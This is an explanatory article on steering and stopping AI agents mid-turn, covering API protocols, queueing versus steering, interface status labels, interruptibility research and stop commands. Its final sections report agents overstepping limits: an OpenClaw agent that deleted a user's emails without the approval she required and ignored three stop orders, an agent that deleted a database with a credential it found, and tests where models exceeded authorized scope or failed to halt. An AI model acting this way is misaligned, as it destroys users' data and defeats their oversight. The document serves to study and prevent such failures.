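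- **Between output items.** The model would finish its current output item, here its reasoning, and see the message at 3 seconds, before it starts writing the refund call. OpenAI's API works this way.
- **Between tool steps.** The harness adds the message to its next request to the model, after the current tool call has returned. The model would see it at 10 seconds, four seconds after the customer was paid. GitHub's SDK works this way, and so does Trigger.dev, a service for running agents.

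The employee sent the message three seconds before the refund began, but with the last design it arrives too late.

### OpenAI's steering events

OpenAI supports steering only for GPT-6 models and only over WebSocket. OpenAI's *Mid-turn steering* sets out the sequence:

1. The harness sends `response.create` to start a response. The API replies with `response.created`, which includes an identifier such as `resp_1`.
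2. When the employee writes a message, the harness sends it in a `response.steer` event:

```json
{
  "type": "response.steer",
  "previous_response_id": "resp_1",
  "input": "Do not refund order 7."
}
```

3. The API replies with `response.steer.accepted` and an identifier for the message.
4. The model finishes its current output item. Any hosted tools already running, which are tools on OpenAI's own servers, finish too.
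5. The response ends with `response.incomplete` and the reason `steered`. If the model finishes normally before steering can interrupt it, the response ends with `response.completed` instead.
6. The API automatically starts a new response with the message in its context and sends another `response.created`. According to OpenAI's *Streaming events*, this second response commits the queued message.

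In step 3, "accepted" means only that the message is in the queue. If the shop's screen displays "Accepted" next to "Do not refund order 7", the employee may think the refund is cancelled even though the model hasn't seen the message.

Step 5 can also cause trouble, because an incomplete response normally indicates a problem. OpenAI's basic WebSocket examples raise an error when they receive one. A developer who adds steering to that code has to exempt `steered` from that check, or the harness may treat a successful correction as a failure and restart the task.

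A steering event can contain only user messages, so it can't remove a tool or change a setting. The new response inherits the original settings, but limits on tokens and tool calls reset with each response. If a developer has capped each response at ten web searches, every steering message could allow ten more. To limit the whole turn, the developer has to enforce the cap in the harness.

OpenAI also states that steering does not change output the application has already received, undo earlier actions or cancel tools that have started.

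### When the model is waiting for a tool result

The shop runs its tools in its own code, so most of the agent's responses end with a tool call, and the API can't continue until the harness returns a result. The API also can't continue while an approval is pending. Until then, a steering message stays in the queue, and the API sends `response.steer.pending` with a list of the results or approvals it needs.

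The harness then sends the result in an ordinary `response.create`. It shouldn't repeat the employee's message, because the server inserts it automatically. The model receives everything in this order:

1. Its own tool call, already in the history
2. The queued steering message
3. The tool result
4. Any other messages the harness includes in the request

This sequence can mislead the model. If the refund of order 7 was already running when the employee wrote, the model still receives "Do not refund order 7" before the payment confirmation, and it might conclude that the payment went out after the instruction. The harness can prevent this by including the payment time in the result and the sending time in the employee's message.

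Mixing two delivery routes can also put the employee's messages in the wrong order. Suppose the harness holds one message to send with the tool result, and the employee then steers with a newer one. The server puts the steered message first, so the model sees the older message last and may treat it as the latest instruction. This is less likely if the harness sends every message by the same route.

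A more serious problem occurs if the employee writes at 3.5 seconds, when the model is halfway through writing the refund call. The model finishes the call, and the API then requires a result for it before the model can see the message. The obvious way to get a result is to issue the refund, but then the model would see "Do not refund order 7" only after the refund had been issued.

The harness can instead skip running the tool and return "Not run: the employee sent a new message before this refund started" as the result. The model then receives the message and the result together and can decide again.

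An approval request can hold up a message in the same way. If the employee types a correction instead of clicking "Decline", the correction stays in the queue until the harness returns a decision. The shop's interface could treat a new message as declining the request.

### "Do not refund order 7"

The table shows the result of sending the same message at three different times, under OpenAI's protocol and the timeline above. It excludes network delays and assumes the model follows the message once it receives it.

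| Message sent | What is under way | When the model sees it | Does the customer get $45? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | Reasoning | 3 s | No |
| 3.5 s | Writing the refund call | 4 s if the harness holds the refund, otherwise 10 s | Only if the harness runs the call |
| 5 s | The refund | 10 s | Yes, at 6 s |

In the last case, the employee writes after the response has completed. The harness can put the message in the request that returns the refund's result. The model sees it four seconds after the customer received the money. The message can still stop the agent from emailing the customer about the refund, and the agent can tell the employee that the payment went through.

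A short delay and a check would prevent the 5-second case. The harness could hold each refund for five seconds before sending it to the payment system. The refund of order 7 would then be due at 9 seconds. Just before sending it, the harness would check whether the employee had written anything that wasn't in the request that produced the call. It would find the message from 5 seconds, return the call as "not run", and let the model read the message first.

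This check doesn't need to interpret the message, so it would also hold a refund if the employee had only written "Thanks". That adds just one extra step. The delay is a bigger drawback, since holding ten refunds one after another adds 50 seconds, though the harness can cut this to five by holding them all together. The shop could also put a "hold" button next to each order, which would block that order's refund in code even if the model misread the message.

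The check is even more useful when the model requests all ten refunds at once. Suppose each takes six seconds and the harness runs them one after another, so that order 7 starts at 36 seconds. At 10 seconds, the employee writes "Do not refund order 7." *Steering queue*, from the documentation of the open-source assistant OpenClaw, describes a runtime called Pi that runs the whole batch of tool calls before checking for messages. With that design, the shop's harness would receive the message 26 seconds before starting the unwanted refund, but would pass it to the model only at 60 seconds, after all ten payments. If the harness checked before each refund, it would finish the second, return the other eight as "not run" and give the model the message at 12 seconds.

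### How long a message waits

With OpenAI's protocol, the delay before the model sees a message is roughly:

*D* = max(*i*, *h*) + *c* + *s*

- *i* is the time left in the current output item.
- *h* is the time left in any hosted tools that are running.
- *c* is the time the harness then takes to return any results or approvals the API needs.
- *s* is the time it takes to start the new response.

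The formula uses the larger of *i* and *h* because the model and the hosted tools can finish at the same time. For the message at 1 second, *i* is 2 and the delay is about 2 seconds. For the message at 5 seconds, *c* is 5. If messages can enter only between tool steps, *i* covers the rest of the response. After a message enters, it takes a little longer to affect what the agent does, because the model has to read it and generate something new.

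Long steps increase the average wait more than one might expect, because a message is more likely to arrive during a long step than a short one. If messages arrive at random moments and wait for the current step to end, the average wait is:

average wait = E[*L*²] / (2 E[*L*])

Here *L* is the length of a step, and E means the average over all steps. Suppose a turn has nine steps of 2 seconds and one of 60 seconds, so the average step lasts 7.8 seconds. The formula gives a typical wait of 23.3 seconds, compared with 3.9 seconds for half the average step, because the 60-second step takes up 77% of the turn.

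Shortening or splitting the slowest tool therefore helps most. Running a tool in the background also helps, because the model can continue and see new messages before the tool finishes. OpenClaw has a "Send now" button that interrupts running tools, if they support it, so that a waiting message can reach the model. This would suit a slow courier lookup but would be dangerous for a refund, because stopping the harness's request might not stop the payment.

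### Messages that arrive late or get lost

The turn may end while the employee is still typing a steering message. GitHub's SDK then moves the message to the front of the queue for the next turn, Trigger.dev also answers it in the next turn, and Kiro treats it as an ordinary prompt.

Codex instead rejects the message if the turn has ended. OpenAI's *Codex App Server*, the guide to the interface that other software uses to control Codex, describes a `turn/steer` request that must include the active turn's identifier. The request fails if the identifier doesn't match or no turn is active. Codex previously used the same request to start a turn and to steer one. *feat(app-server): turn/steer API (#10821)*, a note on the change, explains that an application could treat a message as steering when the server had already finished the turn and started a new one.

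The difference matters because a message can change meaning in a new turn. "Skip the next one" refers to order 8 if it arrives during the seventh refund. If it arrives after the agent finishes the list, the agent may apply it to the first order on tomorrow's list. Rejecting the message lets the employee decide whether it still makes sense, but only if they notice the rejection. Naming the order in the message avoids the ambiguity in either design.

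A lost connection is a bigger risk with OpenAI's protocol. A queued steering message exists only on the current WebSocket connection, and OpenAI doesn't store it with the response. If the connection drops before the new response begins, the message may be lost even though the API accepted it. A connection lasts at most 60 minutes, so a long turn may need several.

OpenAI advises developers to record each steering message and compare the record with the events and history before sending anything again. Resending every message automatically could cause errors. For example, if the model receives "Add $5 to each remaining refund" twice, it may add $10. The instruction "Each remaining refund should include the $5 delivery charge" is safer to repeat because it describes the result the employee wants.

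Vectara avoids the problem by saving every accepted message in a permanent list of events. An application that loses its connection can later read the events after the last one it received and check whether the message is there.

Compaction could also remove a message that has just arrived. Trigger.dev prevents this by compacting the history first and then adding the message, so the model receives the employee's exact words after the summary.

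### Default settings in four products

| Product | What happens to a new message by default | When a steering message enters | How to choose the other option |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub Copilot SDK | Queued | Before the next request to the model, after any tool call in progress | Set `mode` to `immediate` |
| Kiro | Steered | At the next "safe point", without interrupting an action | Ctrl+S |
| Replit Agent | Steered | During the active turn | Ctrl+Enter, or Cmd+Enter on a Mac |
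| Codex in the terminal | Steered | During the active turn | Tab |

Several products have switched their default from queueing to steering. Codex did so, according to a note reproduced in *Agent IDE*, a modified version of Codex. Replit's older *Message Queue* page describes messages being queued automatically, but Replit now steers them. Amp made the same switch so that its coding agent would act on feedback sooner and waste less time on unnecessary checks, according to *Steer, Don't Queue*. Amp still queues commands such as shipping the code, because users usually want the agent to finish first.

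GitHub recommends queueing by default because it is predictable and doesn't disrupt work in progress. But the command-line version of Copilot has no separate queue and treats every message sent during a task as steering.

For an agent that moves money, steering is the safer default. If the harness queues "Do not refund order 7", the model receives it only after all ten refunds. If the harness steers "Then list the refunds by courier", the worst likely result is a list made too early. Amp suggests phrasing such requests as "When done, then…" instead of "Now,…", though this works only if the model waits.

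Kiro holds only one waiting steering message and adds any later ones to it. If the employee writes "Do not refund order 7" and then "Sorry, I meant order 8", the model gets both together and has to work out that the second replaces the first. Replit's queue lets the user edit, delete or reorder waiting messages, or move one into the active turn with "Steer now".

Ctrl+Enter does different things in different tools. In Replit, it queues a message by default. In the coding tool Cursor, it sends the message immediately for the agent to consider alongside its current work, according to a forum thread, *Cursor's queued message doesn't work well with Codex models*. In the coding assistant Augment Code, it interrupts the current turn. Someone who uses more than one of these tools could cancel a task while trying to add to it.

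A button's label can also be misleading. In *A practical Codex app Steer workflow*, a user reports that steering messages in the Codex app took effect only after the current turn had finished, as if queued. The report doesn't establish the cause, but the turn may have had no remaining point where a message could enter. This can happen when the agent is writing a final answer without calling any more tools.

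### What the interface should show

The employee needs to know how far a message has got. One label such as "Sent" can't show this, so the interface should have at least three:

| Status | What the harness needs before showing it | What the employee can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Received | The server has accepted the message | It is waiting, and the agent may still refund order 7 |
| Seen | The message is in a request that the model has started processing | The model can take it into account |
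| Applied | The agent's later actions match the message | Order 7 has no refund, and the harness has blocked or withdrawn any pending one |

With OpenAI's protocol, an application can show "Received" when it gets `response.steer.accepted`, and "Seen" when it gets the `response.created` event for the response that includes the message. Trigger.dev sends the application a separate confirmation when it adds a message to the model's context. The application can then remove the message from its waiting list and display it at the point in the conversation where it entered. Displaying it there also helps anyone who later investigates a wrong refund, because the employee may have typed the message several tool calls earlier. The log should record both when the employee typed the message and when it entered the context.

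When someone messages a Trigger.dev agent through Slack, the connector immediately adds an eyes emoji to the message, before deciding whether to include it in the current turn or leave it for the next one. The person could easily take the emoji to mean that the model has read the message.

The "Applied" status should depend on records of what the agent did. Kiro's agent reports how it handled a steering message, which is useful, but the model writes this report itself and can be wrong. For order 7, the harness can check the payment records. If the refund has already gone through, the interface should display "Too late: $45 refunded at 14:02:06" so the employee can decide whether to contact the customer. Code can't judge whether the agent has followed a message such as "Make the emails friendlier", so the status should stay at "Seen" until the employee has checked the emails.

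The interface should also show which action is running and whether a new message can still affect it. OpenClaw labels a waiting message "Queued behind the current turn", so users know the agent will finish its current work first. The shop could put "Payment in progress" next to order 7 and "Not started" next to orders 8 to 10.

If a message fails or the employee cancels the turn, the interface should keep the text. According to Cunningham in *tui*, Codex's terminal program shows a steering message as pending until Codex records it in the conversation. If the user interrupts the turn first, the program puts the unsent text back in the input box, where the user can edit it, send it again or delete it.

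## How models respond to being interrupted

Even when an interrupting message reaches the model in time, the model may treat it as possibly fake, acknowledge it but carry on as before, or follow it but drop the rest of the task. Researchers have measured all of these failures, though mostly on models from 2025.

### Cutting into a model's reasoning

Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, tested models on mathematics and programming problems. They first let a model solve a problem undisturbed and recorded its reasoning. Then they cut the reasoning off 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the way through, inserted an interruption, and had the model continue. They compared its accuracy at each cut point with its accuracy without interruption.

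| Interruption | What the researchers inserted | What an employee might write |
|---|---|---|
| Hard stop | A marker that ends the reasoning | "Stop thinking and answer" |
| Request to hurry | A note that the user wants an answer as soon as possible | "Quick, the customer is on the phone" |
| Update | Information that changes the right answer | "Late now means more than ten days" |

The easiest problems came from GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic questions. Harder math problems came from MATH-500, and the hardest from AIME, a contest for strong American high-school students. The programming problems came from LiveCodeBench. The main models, Qwen3-8B, gpt-oss-20b and Magistral Small 1.2, are all open-weight because the experiment requires editing a model's reasoning, which providers of hosted models don't allow.

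For the updates, the researchers altered each problem so that the update would restore the original. One altered problem asks for the smallest possible perimeter of a triangle with two sides of length 10 and a third side of prime length, which is 22. The update changes the two equal sides to 8, allows any whole number for the third, and asks for the largest perimeter, which is 31. A model that misses any part of the update gets the wrong answer.

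Because the original problems are public, the models could have answered from memory. To check, the researchers gave them the altered problems without the updates. The models almost never gave the original answers, so they were evidently solving the problems they were given.

### Reasoning that spills into the answer

Models were generally more accurate the later a hard stop cut off their reasoning. When the cut came early on AIME or LiveCodeBench problems, they sometimes continued reasoning in the answer, making it up to ten times its usual length. Wu and colleagues call this reasoning leakage.

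In programming tasks, the models often moved their reasoning into comments, which are notes in a program that the computer ignores. One answer starts with ordinary code, then has a long run of comments, including "So I'm stuck again", before it finishes the program.

In a stricter version, the researchers also began the answer for the model in the required format. This made the mathematics answers shorter and less accurate, but had little effect on code, where the model could still reason in comments. The smallest model they tested, Qwen3-1.7B, sometimes answered first and reasoned afterwards. In a problem about three people's ages, it gave 12, then worked through the steps and reached the correct answer, 24. Software that reads only the first answer would have used 12.

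A hard stop therefore doesn't guarantee a quick or cheap reply. A developer who needs one can also limit the length of the answer, but the model may then reach the limit before it finishes.

### Panic after a request to hurry

A model that is asked to hurry can still keep reasoning. Accuracy hardly changed on the easier problems but fell by up to 30% on AIME and LiveCodeBench, largely because models sometimes stopped reasoning almost at once. The researchers call this "panic" and counted a case whenever a model ended its reasoning after using less than 1% of its remaining context space.

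In one problem, a player wins a prize by matching at least two of four lottery numbers, and the model has to find the chance that a prizewinner matched all four. gpt-oss-20b had already worked out that 115 of the 210 draws win a prize. Only one draw matches all four, so the chance is 1 in 115. After the request to hurry, the model repeated the correct count of 115 in its answer but then gave the chance as 1 in 105.

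The table shows how often gpt-oss-20b panicked.

| Point of interruption | AIME | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 27.2% | 5.0% |
| 30% | 30.5% | 8.3% |
| 50% | 18.8% | 7.1% |
| 70% | 11.1% | 6.0% |
| 90% | 4.6% | 4.9% |

Neither a larger model nor a prompt for shorter reasoning reduced panic. In one comparison, the panic rate was 52.8% for gpt-oss-120b and 30.7% for gpt-oss-20b. Telling Qwen3-8B to reason in short notes raised its panic rate on AIME from 3.8% to 13.1%.

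Asking late can also be counterproductive. At the 90% point, some models generated more text than they would have without the request, because they reasoned about the request itself.

Checking a delivery date against a ten-day rule is closer to the easy problems than to AIME, so interrupting the shop's agent with "Quick, the customer is on the phone" may do little harm. The risk is greater when the agent has to reconcile several payments and partial refunds.

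### Doubting a genuine update

Updates caused the largest losses. Accuracy fell by up to 60% when the new information came late in the reasoning. In many of the failures, the model questioned whether the update was right and went back to the original problem. Wu and colleagues call this self-doubt, and attribute about 80% of the update errors at the 30% cut to it. (GPT-5 classified the errors, and the researchers agreed with it on 88% of a sample of 50.)

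In one programming problem, judges give scores from 0 to *y*, and the update corrects the range to between 1 and *y*. The model reread the problem, found that the two ranges differed, and began weighing one against the other, even though its standing instructions had told it to expect updates from the user and to use them.

Self-doubt was more common in mathematics than in programming, and gpt-oss showed very little of it. Adding a few sentences after the update, written as if the model were thinking them, reduced self-doubt. The sentences stated that the model had verified that the update came from the user and now needed to revise its reasoning.

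This vouching prompt eliminated the loss on GSM8K and MATH-500 but only reduced it on AIME and LiveCodeBench, and Qwen3-8B remained especially fragile on code. A reworded version worked equally well, so the exact phrasing didn't matter.

The results also depended on where the update appeared. In the main tests, the researchers put it inside the model's own reasoning, which the interface treats as part of the assistant's turn. They also tried ending the reasoning and putting the update in a new user message.

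| Placement of the update | Result |
|---|---|
| In the reasoning, without vouching | Least accurate |
| In a new user message | More accurate |
| In the reasoning, with vouching | Most accurate, usually by a small margin |

Users don't normally write inside a model's reasoning, so a model has some reason to distrust text that appears there, and this may cause part of the self-doubt. OpenAI's steering adds the employee's correction as a user message, which is closer to the second row, so the 60% figure may overstate the problem for such systems. The comparison is less precise because Qwen3 and Magistral also had trouble keeping to the required format after a new user message.

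Developers can't add text to a hosted model's hidden reasoning to vouch for an employee's corrections. They could put a similar sentence in the employee's message, but an attacker could copy that sentence into an order note, so it can't replace a separate channel for the corrections.

### Continuing or starting again

An employee with an important correction can steer the agent or cancel the turn and start another. Wu and colleagues found that continuing usually took fewer tokens than starting again. With the vouching prompt, gpt-oss-20b's reasoning on programming problems never exceeded 110% of its usual length, wherever the update came, and its accuracy stayed level. Stopping the reasoning at 90% of its usual length and starting again would bring the total to about 190%.

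On AIME, starting again would have taken more computation but given better answers, because the corrected problem is the original problem, and the models solved more of the originals when they weren't interrupted. A fresh start is therefore worth considering when a correction comes late in work on a hard question with no side effects.

The shop's agent can't start over in the same way, because cancelling the turn doesn't reverse the six refunds it has already paid. A new turn would need the corrected instructions and a record of those refunds.

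### InterruptBench: changing the request during a web task

*When Users Change Their Mind* (Zou, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on tasks where they may have to correct changes they have already made to a website, a problem that doesn't arise in mathematics. Its benchmark, InterruptBench, has 165 tasks on working copies of five kinds of website, including an online shop, a map and a discussion forum. An agent works through each task by clicking and typing, normally in no more than 30 steps.

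The researchers had Claude Opus 4.5 split each task into an opening request and a later message, and checked the results by hand. The message could do one of three things:

- **Addition:** it supplies a missing detail, such as "Include the delivery charge."
- **Revision:** it corrects a mistake, such as "Sorry, I meant the June orders."
- **Retraction:** it removes a condition, such as "Forget the $20 minimum."

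The researchers first ran the agent on the opening request alone and counted its actions to decide when to interrupt it. They then replayed the run and inserted the message, by default 60% of the way through. The websites kept any changes the agent had made before the message arrived.

The main measure is the share of tasks that the agent completes within *k* actions of receiving the message:

SR(*k*) = (number of tasks with *τ* ≤ *k*) / (total number of tasks)

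Here *τ* is the number of actions the agent takes to succeed after the message. Suppose an agent gets four tasks and succeeds on three of them, after 3, 8 and 20 actions, but never on the fourth. SR(10) is then 50% and SR(30) is 75%.

For additions, Claude Opus 4.5 reached about 50% after ten actions and 55% after thirty. Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from about 40% to 44%, and Claude Haiku 4.5 from 33% to 38%. The curves for the other three models flattened similarly. Agents that adapted usually did so within ten actions, so an employee who sees no change by then has little reason to keep waiting.

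| Model | Success within 30 actions of an addition | Extra tokens per task | Success after three mixed messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 55% | 138 | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 671 | 41% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 38% | 1,699 | 39% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 30% | 186 | 21% |
| Qwen3 | 26% | 38 | 24% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 23% | 89 | 14% |

The extra tokens are relative to a run in which the agent never received the message. The number of actions differed by less than one on average, so most of the extra tokens were in the text the models generated between actions. The increase was largest for failures. On tasks that Haiku failed both with and without the message, it used an average of 2,624 more tokens when it got the message.

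The type of message mattered too. These are Opus 4.5's success rates, calculated from the paper's task counts:

| Message | Without the message | With the message |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 13% | 55% |
| Revision | 2% | 54% |
| Retraction | 30% | 52% |

An agent that never learns of a correction almost always gets the wrong result, while one that keeps an unnecessary condition may still get the right one. Receiving a message can also cause an agent to fail. Mistral Large 3 completed 21 of the retraction tasks without the message but failed 10 of those 21 with it. Some of these failures may be due to chance, since agents don't always succeed again on tasks they have completed before.

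An agent can seem to adapt to an interruption without doing so. In one example, the user asks whether walking or driving to a university is faster, then adds that the trip starts at Randyland, a museum. The agent acknowledges the new starting point but leaves the old one in the map's "From" field, so it reports times for the wrong route. The shop's agent could likewise agree to a new refund amount and then submit a form with the old amount.

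### Several messages and late messages

In a separate test, the researchers sent up to three messages in one run, mixing additions, revisions and retractions. Opus 4.5's success rate rose from 5% with no messages to 21% with one, 36% with two and 42% with three. Each message contained information that the agent needed, so agents that received fewer messages had less information. The results therefore don't show that interrupting an agent more often improves its work.

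The single-message tests, where one message supplied all the missing information, are a fairer comparison. Opus 4.5 succeeded in 52–55% of those tasks, compared with 42% when the information came in three parts. The requests weren't identical, but the gap suggests that one complete correction works better than several partial ones.

Zou and colleagues also conclude that later messages can interfere with earlier ones, because DeepSeek-V3.1 did slightly worse after three messages than after two. The difference is one task out of 165, too small to support that conclusion.

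Unlike the models in Wu and colleagues' tests, Opus 4.5 wasn't hurt by late messages. Its success rate was 47% when the message came 20% of the way through and 57% when it came at 80%. This is probably because work on a website often remains useful after a correction. An agent that has already found the right page needs to change only one field, while a proof based on the wrong number may be worthless. The researchers report that smaller models did worse with late messages, but their table has identical figures for Haiku and DeepSeek at three of the four positions, which looks like a copying error.

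InterruptBench can't show how much harm an interruption does, because no run gave the agent the whole request from the start. In the comparison runs, the agent never received the missing information at all. Opus 4.5's result of 55% may therefore reflect the difficulty of the websites as much as the difficulty of changing course.

### The interruption or the changed request?

A better comparison gives the model the same information with and without an interruption. *EchoChain* (Modi, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) did this with four voice assistants, using 200 conversations in which the user interrupted the assistant while it was speaking and added or changed a requirement. The best, Grok Voice Agent, passed 48.5% of the conversations, and the worst, Gemini Live, passed 16.5%.

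They found three patterns of failure, which would look like this in the shop:

| Failure | What the assistant does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Contextual inertia | Acknowledges the message but doesn't apply it | Agrees to add the delivery charge, then refunds the old amount |
| Interruption amnesia | Forgets an earlier requirement | Stops asking before refunds over $200 |
| Objective displacement | Deals only with the message | Answers a question about order 4417 and never refunds the rest |

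For 48 of the conversations, the researchers also let the assistant finish speaking before the user gave the same information. Failures across the four models fell by 40%, from 92 to 55. This is evidence that the interruption itself caused some of the errors, but the drop probably overstates the effect because the researchers built the benchmark from conversations in which at least one model seemed to have failed after an interruption. Some of those failures happened by chance, so the models would have failed less often on a second attempt even if interrupted again. This selection also makes the pass rates lower than they would be in ordinary use.

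More than half of the failures remained when nobody interrupted. Newer models also struggle when users change their requests between turns. In *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, Tack, Laban and Neville (2026) turned single requests into seven-turn conversations in which the user revealed details gradually, revised some of them and switched between related tasks. GPT-5.5's accuracy fell from 99.0% to 80.5% on arithmetic and from 86% to 80% on software bugs.

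Simple corrections lowered accuracy only slightly. GPT-5.5 solved 97.0% of the arithmetic problems with revisions alone, but 87.5% with task switches alone. For the shop, a correction such as "Late means ten days" should therefore be easier to follow than "Leave the refunds, list the couriers, then go back to the refunds."

Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When Users Change Their Minds*, found larger losses. Their benchmark, IntentFlux, mixes additions, replacements and withdrawals over many turns. These are the shares of 125 tasks that three of their eight models got completely right:

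| Model | Final request given at once | Few changes | Many changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 59.2% | 34.4% | 18.4% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 63.2% | 38.4% | 26.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 60.8% | 37.6% | 22.4% |

Conversation length accounted for only a small part of the drop. The average score was 0.78 out of 1 for a single request, 0.47 for conversations with changes, and 0.73 for conversations with the same number of turns but no changes. On tool-calling tasks, however, scores rose slightly as the number of changes increased. A common error on these tasks was putting the new value in the wrong argument, which a harness can sometimes catch by checking the call.

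Together these results suggest that better timing would solve only part of the problem. A model that can't keep track of which instructions still apply will make mistakes whether the correction comes during the turn or after it.

### Restating the request and training the model

One remedy is to restate everything the user currently wants. When Tack and colleagues did this at every turn, GPT-5.5's accuracy on database questions with task switches rose from 65% to 75%, still short of the 80% it reached with a single request.

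Zhang and colleagues had a second model keep the list. After each message, it removed any requirement the user had replaced or withdrawn, along with conclusions that depended on it. This raised Qwen3.5-122B's average score from 0.37 to 0.47. Ordinary summaries of the history had little effect, with scores of 0.35 and 0.39, because a summary can keep an old requirement next to its replacement. However, simpler recaps with the same computing budget worked about as well as the list, so the removal step may not explain the gain.

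Even a perfect list raised the score only to 0.55, compared with 0.78 when the model received the final request on its own. The old conversation remained in the context and apparently still misled the model. This is another reason to start a new conversation after a major change, provided the new one includes a record of completed actions.

Training can also help. Zhang and colleagues trained a 35-billion-parameter model to handle requests that change between turns, using examples in which a teacher model worked out the current requirements in its reasoning. The trained model's score on changing requests rose from 0.30 to 0.46, while its score on unchanged requests fell from 0.75 to 0.72. Wu and colleagues propose training models to handle interruptions during reasoning by rewarding correct answers and penalizing leakage, panic and self-doubt, but they haven't tried it.

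Training models to respond to interruptions would need examples in which the right response is to carry on. Otherwise, a model might learn to change course whenever anything interrupts it. *Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents* (2026) compares ways of giving coding agents automated advice. With one set of standard advice, MiniMax-M2.5 solved 15 tasks it had previously failed and failed 15 it had solved.

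### GPT-6 Astra and instructions not to act

OpenAI acknowledges that its earlier models sometimes treated steering messages as new goals and lost track of the original request or its limits. This combines what Modi and colleagues call objective displacement with amnesia. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as better at taking in new requirements and answering side questions without dropping the main task, but its developer guide includes no measurements.

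OpenAI has tested a related ability: staying within an authorized scope on difficult or impossible tasks. In its test, GPT-5.6 Sol without its usual safeguards went beyond the authorized target 48% of the time, and Astra never did. The limits in that test were there from the start, and respecting them is different from noticing a new limit after an agent has already issued six refunds.

Wu and colleagues' updates and the messages in InterruptBench all help the model complete its task. Neither study tests a command to stop or an instruction to leave part of the task undone, such as "Do not refund order 7." Munirathinam (2026), in *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?*, told agents to halt partway through a task, and compliance ranged from 0% for GPT-4o-mini to 80% for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

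The shop can measure both kinds of instruction in a test copy of its payment system, by adding a third version, C, to the matched-pair test for stale assumptions:

| Version | When the agent learns of the ten-day rule |
|---|---|
| A | In the first message |
| B | In a new turn, after it has listed the late orders but before it has refunded any |
| C | During the turn, at the same point in the work |

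If the agent makes more mistakes in B than in A, it has trouble with changed requests. If it makes more in C than in B, the interruption adds to the problem, and queueing the correction while holding all refunds might be safer than steering. To test a ban, the shop could run the three versions again with "Do not refund order 7" in place of the new rule. It should then count the payments for order 7 and check that the agent still refunds the other nine.

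## Stopping an agent and asking for approval

An agent told "Do not refund order 7" can continue with the other nine orders. Sometimes the employee wants everything to stop, but a message may not be enough, because some models continue when told to halt. The harness can stop an agent without relying on the model, but each method ends only part of the work.

### What each kind of stop leaves running

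Suppose the agent has paid four refunds and the payment system is processing the fifth. A background job is fetching delivery dates from the courier, and a subagent is emailing customers.

| Method | Fifth refund | Background job and subagent | Refunds six to ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send the message "Stop" | Continues | Continue | Stop only if the model reads the message and follows it |
| Cancel the turn | Continues | Depends on the harness | The main agent doesn't start them |
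| Kill running tools and subagents | May still go through | End | Nothing is left to start them |
| Revoke the payment credential | May still go through | Continue, so customers still get emails | The payment system rejects them |

Cancelling the turn ends the loop, because the harness stops calling the model. Killing a tool ends a process on the shop's computers, but has no effect on a request that has already reached the payment system. Revoking the credential works even if the employee doesn't know what is still running, because the payment system then rejects new refunds from every process using that credential. It also cuts off any other program with the same credential, so each agent should have its own. And it wouldn't stop an agent that had found a different credential, as the agent that deleted PocketOS's database had.

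Products differ in what their stop commands cover. In Codex, interrupting a turn used to also cancel the programs it had started. Since a change in March 2026, an interruption leaves background terminals running, according to OpenAI's *Preserve background terminals on interrupt and rename cleanup command to /stop*. OpenAI's *Slash commands in Codex CLI* lists separate commands for these terminals: `/ps` to list them and `/stop` to end them. In OpenClaw, `/stop` aborts the session's work, clears its queue and cancels its active subagents. Someone who switches from OpenClaw to Codex could therefore type `/stop` and leave the agent working. Claude Code has a separate shortcut for killing background subagents, which users must press twice within three seconds, according to Anthropic's Claude Code documentation.

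In the command-line version of GitHub Copilot, each press of Ctrl+C removes one queued prompt until the queue is empty, and the next press cancels the current operation. A file write already in progress still completes, which GitHub says protects against corrupted files. Pressing Esc while a permission request is open denies that request and lets the agent continue without the tool.

OpenClaw's *Sub-agent concurrency, recovery, and stopping* explains that subagents keep running if the agent that started them finishes or times out. One of OpenClaw's programming commands for aborting a chat doesn't stop them unless the command specifies a particular run. Recently interrupted subagents also resume automatically after a restart, so an employee who restarts the software to stop a runaway subagent may start it again unless they cancel it first.

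The shop's stop button could combine the methods in this order:

1. Refuse every new tool call, including calls from subagents and generated programs.
2. Cancel the main turn and all subagents.
3. Kill background lookups, but wait for replies to refunds already sent, because abandoning them would leave their outcome unknown.
4. Revoke the payment credential if any process doesn't confirm that it has ended.
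5. Compare the payment and email records with the list, and show the employee what went through.

Refusing new calls comes first because the other steps take time. OpenClaw warns that acknowledging a stop request doesn't mean all cleanup has finished, and it reports how many subagents it stopped and how many it failed to stop. The shop's screen should likewise display "Stopping" until the checks finish.

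### An agent that kept deleting emails

In February 2026, Summer Yue, Meta's director of AI alignment, asked an OpenClaw agent to look through her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete. She told it not to act without her approval. The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission* reports that this had worked for weeks on a test inbox. Her real inbox was much larger and triggered compaction, during which, she says, the agent lost the instruction to wait. It then began clearing out old messages in bulk.

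Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, reproduces Yue's account and describes her screenshots. At 6:00 pm, Yue asked the agent what it was doing. She wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03. The agent kept issuing commands, including one labelled as a loop to continue until everything old was gone. Yue couldn't stop it from her phone, so she ran to the computer it was on and killed the processes there. OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) reports the loss of hundreds of emails, while AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* describes an attempt to delete them.

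The agent started without permission, and three orders to stop had no effect. Compaction explains only the first failure. The messages may have waited behind work in progress, or the model may have received them and carried on. Yue later asked the agent whether it remembered her instruction, and it replied, "Yes, I remember. And I violated it." Her question repeated the instruction, so the model could have agreed without having kept the original, and the reply may not contradict the compaction explanation.

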